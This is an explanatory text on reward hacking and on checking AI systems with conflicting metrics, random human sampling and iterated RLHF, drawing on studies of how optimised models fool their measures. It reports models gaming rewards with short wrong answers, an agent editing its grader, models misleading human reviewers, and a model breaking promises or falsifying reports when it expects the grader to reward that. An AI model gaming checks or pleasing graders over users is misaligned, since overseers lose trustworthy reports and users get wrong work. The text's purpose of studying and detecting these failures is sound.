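Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to the summary example in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. One problem asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A model trained only for correctness worked through the problem in 205 tokens (word fragments) and got the right answer, 4. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens.

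Whether a conflicting pair of metrics works can depend on how they are combined. After training on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, a model with four billion parameters solved 22 percent of the problems when given four attempts at each. When the brevity reward counted only for correct answers, which is a form of gate, the model solved 58 percent, and its responses were 44 percent shorter than after training for correctness alone.

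Li and colleagues explain the failure with a simple model of two strategies. In one example, a quick guess is always short and is right 10 percent of the time, while a careful solution is right 91 percent of the time but short only 10 percent of the time. With one point each for correctness and brevity, the guess averages 1.1 points and the careful solution 1.01, so training drifts towards guessing. If correctness matters nine times as much as brevity, that shift lowers the true value from 0.83 to 0.19.

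For a plain sum, the guess leads by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ),

where η is the chance that an answer satisfies both metrics together and ρ is the chance that a careful solution is right in the remaining cases. The more the metrics conflict, the smaller η is and the larger the advantage of the easy metric. Conflict can therefore make reward hacking worse when one metric is easy, the other is hard, and the reward treats them equally.

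In Li and colleagues' experiments, giving brevity less weight only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model failed for a model of a different size. Designers who choose conflicting metrics still have to decide how much each one matters, and they may have to revisit that decision when the model changes.

### When is it right to maximise a proxy?

With conflicting metrics, the optimiser may settle on a compromise that serves nobody. Manheim warns that when people with incompatible goals agree on a metric without resolving their disagreement, the incentives may make no sense. The optimiser can instead give up on one metric altogether, as with the eight-token answer. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) analyses when each outcome is likely and when it is a mistake.

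Armstrong gives the example of a robot that can stay in a left-hand or a right-hand square. Its designers want it in one of them, and it assigns a slightly higher probability to the left. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Armstrong argues that this policy is reasonable, even though it looks like a typical Goodhart failure, in which a tiny difference in probability makes the other possibility irrelevant. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square, but didn't yet know which square the robot would favor, would still prefer it to commit to one, because it gets no reward while moving between them.

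Armstrong suggests that people object to such extreme policies because they know something about their goals that the reward leaves out, often that returns diminish. Suppose a summary has room for ten sentences, and the designers think there is a 60 percent chance that readers need findings and a 40 percent chance that they need qualifications. If every sentence adds the same value, the best summary has ten sentences of findings, with an expected value of 6, compared with 5 for an even split. If value grows with the square root of the number of sentences of each kind, the best summary has about seven sentences of findings and three of qualifications, so optimising the reward produces a balance without a separate rule.

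The goals can also help each other. A sentence that states a finding with its qualification might be worth 0.7 to either kind of reader. Its expected value is then 0.7, against 0.6 for a sentence of pure findings, so the optimiser chooses the one that serves both readers. But goals can also damage each other. A striking, oversimplified sentence might be worth 1.5 to a reader who wants findings and −0.5 to one who needs qualifications. Its expected value is also 0.7, so the optimiser would prefer it to the sentence of pure findings.

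In the comments on the post, Armstrong distinguishes a weak form of this conflict, in which raising one reward makes the other harder to raise, from a strong form, in which raising one lowers the other. The weak form is roughly competition for something scarce, and the strong form is roughly opposition by definition. Diminishing returns reduce the harm from the weak form but can't remove the strong form. He had called such cases "negative-sum", but dropped the term after a reader pointed out that the rewards in his harmful example added up to more than those in his harmless one.

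The shape of the Pareto front determines how much a mistake in the weights matters. Suppose two metrics each run from 0 to 1. If the front is a quarter circle, maximizing a weighted sum with 55 percent of the weight on the first metric gives scores of about 0.77 and 0.63. Swapping the weights swaps these scores. If the front is a straight line, the same weights give scores of 1 and 0, and swapping them gives 0 and 1. Armstrong expects flat fronts to be more common when goals are directly opposed than when they merely compete for resources. Designers who aren't sure of their weights should therefore be more cautious about metrics that conflict by definition.

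Armstrong also proposes rescaling the candidate rewards so that the optimiser doesn't focus only on whichever is easiest to raise. Li and colleagues tried a version of this by standardising each metric before adding them. Correctness still suffered badly, possibly because the sum still rewarded short wrong answers for being short.

His analysis assumes that the ideal reward is among the candidates and that the optimiser doesn't treat it as less likely than simpler ones. He thinks this is the hardest condition to meet. The summary system doesn't meet it if coverage and brevity are its only metrics, since neither measures accuracy.

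### Can a conflicting metric block real improvements?

A metric that blocks shortcuts may also block changes the designers want. In the earlier table, brevity blocked almost four in five helpful changes. Suppose the system adds the words "in one of two trials", a change of (1, 0, 2) that makes the summary one unit longer and two units more truthful. The true goal rises by 2, but brevity falls. Even if the designers sum the coverage and brevity scores, the total stays the same because the gain in coverage cancels the loss in brevity.

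Designers can reduce this drawback by making the conflict start only when the behaviour becomes excessive. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions people show. Its score ignored synonyms but rose when any listed word matched the reference answer, so the model produced long lists of emotion words. The paper adds a length penalty that applies only when the list is longer than the reference, so the model gains nothing by making its list shorter than that. For a list of 12 words and a reference of 3, the resulting factor is 0.1 in the harshest of the three versions considered, 0.25 in the middle one and about 0.44 in the mildest.

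A limit on summary length would work similarly, though Manheim notes that limits often become targets. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. A summary system with a 200-word limit may likewise learn to write 200 words every time.

A good test for a conflicting metric is whether the best possible system could satisfy it. Hardt and colleagues apply this test to fairness measures in lending. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group. If the groups differ in how often they repay, a lender who predicted every repayment correctly would still fail. Equalised odds requires the same error rates in each group, so a perfect predictor always passes. This measure doesn't conflict with accuracy itself, only with the easy way to raise average accuracy, which is to predict well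 only for the majority. A word limit on summaries passes the test if an excellent summary fits within it.

### What can disagreement between metrics reveal?

The compressed summary remains the most serious objection to conflicting metrics, because a stronger conflict between coverage and brevity over length would not reveal its false statements.

Even so, designers who know that coverage and brevity normally trade off should wonder how the compressed summary scored higher than the careful one on both. If they had paired coverage with the thoroughness rating, a rise in both would have looked normal.

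When both scores rise, the output has often improved, since most random changes that pass both metrics also serve the true goal. But once the conflict between the metrics has blocked padding, exploiting their shared blind spot is one of the few easy ways left for an optimiser to raise both scores. A sudden jump in both is therefore more suspicious than slow progress, unless the designers have just switched to a better model or relaxed a word limit.

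Disagreement between metrics can be just as informative. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and controlled length. Between steps 35 and 40 in one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 even though accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the other two rewards together climbed from 1.187 to 1.883. The separate scores showed that the model had started giving short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong more often, which designers could not have seen from the total alone.

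Yuan and colleagues then used such splits to adjust training automatically. Their method gives more weight to a metric that lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. For one model, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9 percent before training, 37.5 percent after training with fixed weights and 60.7 percent after training with adaptive weights. Averaging all three metrics would have ranked the less accurate version higher, with 75.4 for fixed weights and 66.8 for adaptive ones. The method worked because accuracy was one of the metrics, as it can only shift weight towards qualities that are measured.

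Splits need interpretation, because conflicting metrics are supposed to move apart some of the time. The newsletter article on paired indicators suggests investigating when the team can't explain a split, and treating it as a sign of a possible problem rather than proof of one. Manheim's example is overzealous selling, which raises sales now but reduces repeat purchases later. He also recommends keeping results for subgroups separate, since a combined figure can show a trend in the wrong direction when the groups differ in size. For instance, a summary system's average scores might look stable while its summaries of medical reports become much shorter and those of financial reports become longer.

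Disagreement between several judges of the same quality is a more limited warning because, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), it misses any error they all share. Conflicting metrics have the same weakness if designers look only for disagreement, because the compressed summary does well on both. Designers also have to investigate unexpected agreement. They can't tell from either score whether the system has learned to write better summaries or to leave out the qualifications, so someone has to compare the new summaries with the reports.

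## What can a random sample of human judgements detect?

A person who compares a summary with its report can object to something nobody thought to measure, such as the summary giving a footnote as much space as the main finding. Reviewers lose much of this advantage if their form only has boxes for coverage, brevity and accuracy, because their verdict becomes one more metric. They need to judge the summary as a whole and have room to say what is wrong with it.

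Judges also need to see the material that would reveal a problem. Someone who reads only the compressed summary can't know that the drug failed in one of its two trials. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which tests how well AI monitors spot reward hacking by AI research agents, gives the example of an agent that edits its grader to keep the best of several runs instead of their average. The resulting score looks like any other, so a judge has to see the record of what the agent did.

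### Why must the sample be random and unpredictable?

In a random sample, every summary has a known chance of selection, so the share of faulty summaries in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole. The company could save effort by reviewing only summaries that score low or draw complaints, but it would tend to miss compressed summaries, because these score well and readers rarely complain about a qualification they never saw. If reviewers always check the first twenty summaries on Monday, and those happen to cover financial reports, they learn nothing about the medical ones.

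The optimiser must also be unable to tell in advance which outputs people will check. Suppose reviewers check only the summaries written for one customer, and the designers keep whichever version of the system passes. That version may write carefully for that customer and compress everything else. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because careful writing improves a version's chance of being kept only in the summaries that reviewers check. Checking more of that customer's summaries wouldn't help, since they contain no faults. A simple precaution is to draw the sample after the system has finished writing, using random numbers it can't read.

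### How many checks does it take to find a fault?

Let p be the share of outputs that are bad, d the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad one, and n the number of outputs checked. A single check finds a bad output with probability pd. If the checks are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of summaries are bad and reviewers recognise every one, 100 checks find at least one 63 percent of the time. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the company needs the following numbers of checks:

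| Share of bad outputs (p) | Chance of recognising one (d) | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 |

These numbers hardly depend on how much the system produces. A sample of 299 works about as well for a hundred million summaries as for a hundred thousand.

Sampling suits the typical reward loophole because an optimiser that finds a high-scoring shortcut tends to use it repeatedly. If a fifth of the summaries are compressed, 14 checks are enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose one summary in 10,000 misstates a drug's dose and the company produces a million summaries a year. About 100 of them are dangerous, but a sample of 299 has only a 3 percent chance of including any. For failures that are rare and severe, designers need other protection, such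 as a deliberate search for the circumstances that cause them, or a rule that a pharmacist approves every dose.

Finding no faults in a sample still gives an upper limit on how common they are. By the rule of three, if n independent checks find nothing, one can be 95 percent confident that pd is below about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the rate is probably below 0.57 percent, or one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the test would find nothing 59 percent of the time. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, still too few to rule out that rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes the same calculation for systems that read financial documents. It sets a separate limit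 for each critical mistake, such as a wrong amount or currency, so even a large sample may contain too few cases of one kind.

The limit also depends on d. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad summaries, 299 clean checks show that fewer than 2 percent are bad, rather than fewer than 1 percent. Designers can estimate d by mixing summaries with known faults into the sample, although d may fall later if the system learns to produce faults that reviewers overlook. Reviewer accuracy also matters in *READY or Not* (2026), which studies AI agents that pass difficult cases to people. With the agents unchanged, lowering the reviewers' assumed success rate from 90 to 80 percent raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points.

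### What does a clean sample prove?

Vets face the same problem when trying to show that a herd or a country is free of an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) lists three common assumptions that usually fail: the test is perfect, every animal is equally likely to be infected, and every animal is equally likely to be tested. Vets usually also assume that there are no false alarms, because they investigate every positive result. The company can do the same by having a second reviewer compare each suspect summary with its report.

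The detection formula gives the chance of a clean sample if the system is bad. Designers want to know the chance that the system is good given a clean sample, which also depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose either none of the system's summaries are bad or 1 percent are, and designers think the two equally likely. After 299 clean checks with perfect reviewers, they can be 95 percent sure that the system is good. If they had thought it 90 percent likely to be bad, perhaps because it had been heavily optimised against a metric with a known blind spot, the same checks would make them only 69 percent sure.

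Checks that resemble one another are worth less than the formula suggests. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains how to correct for this when animals come from the same herd. If reviewers take b items from each group, and ρ measures how alike the items within a group are, the required sample grows by a factor of

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

Suppose the reviewers check ten summaries of each of 30 reports, and ρ is 0.2. Then D is 2.8, and their 300 checks give only as much information as about 107 independent ones. Checking one summary of each of 300 reports would avoid this loss.

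### How can a few human labels correct a cheap metric?

Besides finding faults, designers want to know how good the system is on average. An automatic fact-checker can score every summary but may be biased. Human verdicts are closer to the true goal, but a small sample of them gives an imprecise average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for combining the two, which builds on older methods from survey sampling. It was developed for scientists who have many machine predictions and few careful measurements.

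Let f be the automatic score and Y the human verdict. People judge n randomly chosen outputs, and the metric scores those as well as N others. The estimate of average quality is

(average of f over the N outputs) − (average of f − Y over the n outputs).

The second term, called the rectifier, measures how much the metric overrates the outputs that people have judged. Subtracting it removes the metric's bias, whatever the cause.

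Suppose the fact-checker passes 92 percent of 10,000 summaries, and people judge another 200:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker passes | 170 | 16 |
| Fact-checker fails | 2 | 12 |

In this sample the fact-checker passes 93 percent of the summaries and people accept 86 percent, so the rectifier is 7 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 92 − 7 = 85 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is

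1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N),

which comes to 4.1 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 86 percent with a margin of 4.8 points, and it would take about 278 of them to match the combined method. The fact-checker alone would give 92 percent with a margin of only half a point, which is precise but wrong.

The method can do worse than human labels alone if the metric is poor. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies f by a weight λ, which it estimates from the data. A λ of 0 ignores the metric, and a λ of 1 gives the original formula. In the example, the best λ is about 0.76, which barely changes the result.

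Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this approach by comparing machine translation systems on six datasets. For one metric based on a language model, intervals calculated from the metric alone were very narrow but contained the true difference between two systems only about 30 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95 percent. Combining the metric with human labels brought that rate close to 95 percent, and the intervals were still narrower than with human labels alone.

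They also show that, when unlabelled outputs are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric and the human scores, so a correlation of 0.9 saves about 81 percent of the labels and a correlation of 0.5 saves 25 percent. With very few labels, the usual significance test can produce false positives, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi offer a more cautious test for that case.

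When a system is being optimised, the most important assumption is that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same source. If the fact-checker overrates summaries by 7 points before training and by 20 points afterwards, subtracting the old 7 points leaves an error of 13, so designers need fresh human labels after each round of training. If the system has learned to exploit the fact-checker, the correlation between the fact-checker's scores and human judgements will probably have dropped too, and the metric will save fewer labels when its scores are least trustworthy.

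Random sampling also does little to help detect rare failures. One dangerous summary in 1,000 lowers the average by a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the margin of error.

### Should people look where the metrics disagree?

Because disagreement between metrics can be a warning, designers may want to spend more of their human checks on summaries where the metrics disagree. Stratified sampling lets them do this without distorting the overall estimate. They divide the summaries into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. If stratum h holds Nₕ of the N summaries and its sample has an average of ȳₕ, the estimate is

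(N₁/N)ȳ₁ + (N₂/N)ȳ₂ + … .

Each sample average is an unbiased estimate for its own stratum. Weighting these averages by the true sizes of the strata therefore gives an unbiased estimate for all the summaries, however the designers divide the checks among the strata, as long as each stratum gets at least one.

Suppose the metrics agree on 90,000 summaries, 4 percent of which are bad, and disagree on 10,000, of which 40 percent are bad. Overall, 7.6 percent are bad. With 200 human checks, the designers can expect:

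| Checks where metrics agree | Checks where they disagree | Bad summaries found, on average | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 15 | ±3.4 points |
| 157 | 43 | 23 | ±3.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | 44 | ±3.6 points |

Without weighting, the estimate from the even split in the last row would be that 22 percent of all summaries are bad. With weighting, the estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6 percent. The even split gives designers the most examples to learn from, but roughly doubling the checks on the disputed summaries, from 20 to 43, gives the most precise average.

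Targeted checks also find rare faults sooner. Suppose 1 percent of all summaries have a certain fault, and four in five of those are in the disputed tenth. Then 8 percent of the disputed summaries have the fault, and a random sample of 36 of them has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty summary. A random sample of all summaries would need 299 checks for the same chance. The benefit depends on guessing correctly where the faults are, and designers who checked only disputed summaries would still miss the compressed ones.

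Stratified sampling also works with prediction-powered inference. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, grouped outputs by their automatic score, corrected the score separately in each group, and took more human labels where the automatic rater seemed less certain. In one test, raters judged whether the source document supported everything in a summary. With 300 human ratings, the method was about as precise as 600 human ratings used alone.

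Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, investigated which part of such methods reduces error the most. They used existing human judgements of three sets of paired answers and 19 question-answering systems, and revealed only a quarter of the labels to each method. Dividing outputs into ten groups by automatic score and sampling each group in proportion to its size worked well. On the paired answers, the mean squared error was 7 to 62 percent higher without the groups. With the groups in place, even the best linear correction of the scores reduced the error by only another 1 to 5 percent, because grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

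Sampling more heavily where the automatic judge's confidence was low had mixed results. For the question-answering systems, its effect on error ranged from a 49.5 percent fall to a 71.7 percent rise. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top group as good with close to certainty, so the method cut the human checks there from 25 to 5. People accepted only 77 percent of the answers in that group. This is a serious weakness for detecting reward hacking, since an optimiser pushes outputs towards the region where the metric's confidence is high. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling. They also find that reallocating checks after seeing the first human verdicts can bias the result if designers then simply average all the labels in each group.

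### Did a research agent's better scores mean better models?

In 2026, Prolific, a company that sells data from people it recruits for studies, compared an AI agent's metric with people's preferences. Prolific describes the experiment in *When does autoresearch need a human?* and gives the detailed results in *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*

The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, had to improve the training of a small language model with 360 million parameters. The training data were pairs of answers, and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had marked the better answer in each pair. In each experiment the agent changed the training script, ran it, and kept or discarded the change according to a score. The score was the share of unseen pairs in which training had shifted the model towards the answer GPT-4 preferred. An untrained model scores 0.500 by definition. Prolific calls this a held-out metric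 because the pairs were not used for training, but the agent used it to select changes, so it was also an optimisation target.

The agent had 50 attempts, five of which failed for technical reasons. It scored 0.508 once but couldn't repeat that result, and its final choice scored 0.492. A researcher then spent about five minutes asking the same AI model to review the attempts and propose something new. The AI suggested training a small add-on instead of the whole model, and using only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. This produced two models with much higher scores.

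Prolific then had 305 people make 1,507 comparisons. In each one, a person saw two of the five models' answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the better one or called it a tie. Each of the ten pairs of models answered 50 prompts, and about three people judged each pair of answers.

| Model | Agent's metric | Wins against the untrained model, without ties (95% interval) | Overall rank among people |
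|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.500 | – | 5 |
| A: standard training | 0.464 | 52.7% (44–61) | 4 |
| B: agent's final choice | 0.492 | 52.1% (43–61) | 3 |
| C: after the researcher's prompt | 0.628 | 66.4% (58–74) | 1 |
| D: as C, with a larger add-on | 0.648 | 59.7% (51–68) | 2 |

People clearly preferred the higher-scoring model in four of the ten pairings, which were C and D each against A and the untrained model. The other six pairings were too close to call. In direct comparisons, people liked B about as much as C or D, even though it scored far lower than both.

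Prolific reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the metric and people's preferences across the four trained models. With only four models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six. Including the untrained model lowers the correlation to 0.60.

Prolific also concludes that human judgements changed which model it would have released, from D to C. The evidence for this is weak. C ranked first overall, but in direct comparisons D won 52.1 percent of the time, which is consistent with no difference. Each pairing had only about 125 votes that weren't ties, so the margin of error was roughly 9 percentage points. It would take about 2,400 such votes to show that a 52 percent preference was real. The stated margins are also slightly too narrow, because several people judged the same answers and their votes weren't fully independent.

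The study covers one run of one agent on one small model, with prompts that Prolific chose, so the results may not hold for the questions users ask. Prolific also has a commercial interest in showing that human judgements are worth buying. The study didn't test whether an automatic reminder to review its work would have led the agent to the better methods, so it can't show that a person was needed for that step.

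Prolific attributes the mismatch to GPT-4 rating long, heavily structured answers more highly than people do. The participants' comments only partly support this. Of the 856 comments, which an AI model sorted by theme, 181 praised detail, 155 praised structure and 116 praised brevity. Other comments identified faults that the metric could not register directly. One participant objected that an answer had invented a job and a marital status for the user. When a prompt asked why ice floats, all three judges preferred B's simple answer to the one from D, the highest-scoring model. D's answer claimed that the molecules in ice speed up until they reach the speed of sound.

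## What happens when the human judgements become a target too?

Suppose reviewers find that a fifth of the sampled summaries leave out important qualifications. If the company does nothing, the system will go on writing such summaries. If the company trains the system on the reviewers' verdicts, or keeps whichever version they approve most often, the verdicts become another target and Goodhart's law applies to them too. Both methods favour any summary that reviewers approve, including an inaccurate one.

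The damage depends on where the errors come from. If the reward model predicts the reviewers' verdicts badly, more verdicts, or more recent ones, should improve it. But if the reviewers themselves are wrong, more verdicts of the same kind only teach the system their mistakes more precisely.

### Feedback gathered during training

An early project ran into both problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them a score. A person watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent optimised the predicted reward. The person then compared clips of the agent's newer behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons,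 which took less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting every comparison at the start of training, using simulated judgements based on the true score, but this worked poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. The early comparisons had taught the reward model only part of the goal, and the agent soon behaved in ways they didn't cover. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model has to be reliable for the outputs that optimisation will lead to, as well as predict existing verdicts well. This is a strong reason to use human judgements during training, even though doing so makes them a target.

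The same project produced a failure that fresh judgements could not fix. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators saw everything from that camera, so asking them again would have produced the same approval. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

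### Does retraining the reward model solve the problem?

Developers of language models often repeat this cycle. They collect human judgements of the latest version's answers, train a new reward model on those judgements, and train the language model against that reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and time-consuming.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large gold model stood in for the human judges. In each round, they collected the gold model's verdicts on answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model on those verdicts, and used it to optimise a language model with 410 million parameters.

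In the first round, heavy optimisation eventually pushed the gold score below zero. Later rounds narrowed the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small gap remained after four in every design. The best results came from training each reward model on the verdicts from all rounds so far and restarting the system from its original version each time. Training the reward model this way takes more compute each round, and restarting discards what the system has learned. But systems that continued from the previous version kept its faults and often failed to recover.

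In this experiment, the gold model's verdicts are correct by definition. The results show that retraining can largely repair a reward model that predicts those verdicts badly, but they can't show what happens when the judges are wrong.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reward models based on real human preferences to train one language model to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories. In both cases the reward model's score kept rising while the score on a separate benchmark peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60 percent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

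A psychologist comparing two replies has little reason to reject one because it begins with "Okay". The repetition is visible only across many replies, so even good reviewers may miss it if a spot-check shows them one output at a time.

Baldo and colleagues responded by automating the usual repair. Every five training steps, another language model read 32 outputs and could add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge model then checked every output for the listed habits. The benchmark scores were:

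| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best score and reduced the later fall by more than half. Some of the fall after the best version is likely due to chance, so what remains may not all be reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered. Reward hacking still occurred, and the evolving penalties still improved the results.

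Wang and colleagues survey methods for having a system judge itself, which designers might use to avoid paying for new human verdicts. These methods update the evaluator alongside the system without fresh human labels at every step. But Wang and colleagues conclude that human preference data from outside remain necessary, because a system that relies entirely on its own verdicts can learn to exploit them.

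### What if the reviewers are wrong?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how training models on imitations of human judgement affects the human judges. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on verdicts about this kind of task and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

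They then hired 35 people to check answers and 10 students with programming experience to check programs. Each reviewer had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The false approval rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
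|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, reviewers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless. Between 71 and 90 percent of reviewers, depending on the setting, made more errors after the models were trained. In the sampling formula, the chance of recognising a wrong answer fell from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first setting, so finding one would take about 1.7 times as many checks.

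Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way. The reviewers' verdicts in this study were never used as a training reward, so they were strictly a held-out measure. They still became less reliable because the training reward shared their weaknesses.

There are serious doubts about how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the question task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The model being trained saw only the start of each passage, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases was too little to determine the answer, so in those cases it could learn to be persuasive but not to be right.

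Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using the full passages and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text does not fully explain the hacking. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

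The study by Wen and colleagues is still good evidence that reviewers can become less accurate when training rewards whatever looks right to a poorly informed judge, but weak evidence of how often this happens when the judge has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

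Other work supports this concern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier findings that human evaluators tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes sacrifices truth. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

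### Does training make a system side with its grader?

A system may pick up habits that happen to please its judges, such as opening with "Okay". It may also learn to work out what the judges want and do that, even when users want something else. As long as the judges and users want the same thing, either behaviour is hard to tell apart from serving users.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these possibilities by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour and the company's leaders preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, each copy should be more likely than the other to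 behave as the grader in its own documents prefers.

They trained these beliefs into the model because it might disbelieve them, or recognise that it was being tested, if it read them in a prompt. They made the grader's preferences conflict with another party's because a model told only that the grader liked a behaviour might reasonably assume that users liked it too.

The models came from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, a version without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The share of attempts in which it broke the promise was:

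| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference was also much larger late in training in a second test, where the model could finish its work only by falsifying a report, and in harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When the documents set users against company leaders and left out the grader, the differences changed much less, so the later model was not simply more responsive to invented documents in general.

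Højmark and colleagues also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on software tests. On one choice of programming style, the original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the cheating version had probably learned something broader than how to cheat on tests.

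The evidence on how this tendency grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on some of those tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. When Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to favour one party, it usually identified the right party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. The graders in the documents were automatic, so applying the result to human reviewers is an inference.

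If it does apply, the effect of human sampling depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. The late model kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A system like this might write accurate summaries as long as it expected competent reviewers to check them and its reward to depend on their verdicts. It would have much less reason to do so if it expected no check, or expected reviewers to accept a convincing mistake.

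More varied training may not remove a model's tendency to anticipate its graders. Designers normally correct a bad habit by adding cases in which it earns a lower reward. But a model that correctly anticipates each grader does well in the new cases too, so training on them doesn't penalize this strategy.

### What would it cost to keep the judgements reliable?

The company can train on some verdicts and hold out the rest, although holding out only a quarter of them doubles the margin of error. Held-out verdicts also lose some of their value when designers use them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and reviewers judge 200 summaries from each. By chance alone, the version that scores highest will look about 4.6 points better than it is. A new sample from that version corrects this error, but requires reviewers to judge another 200 summaries.

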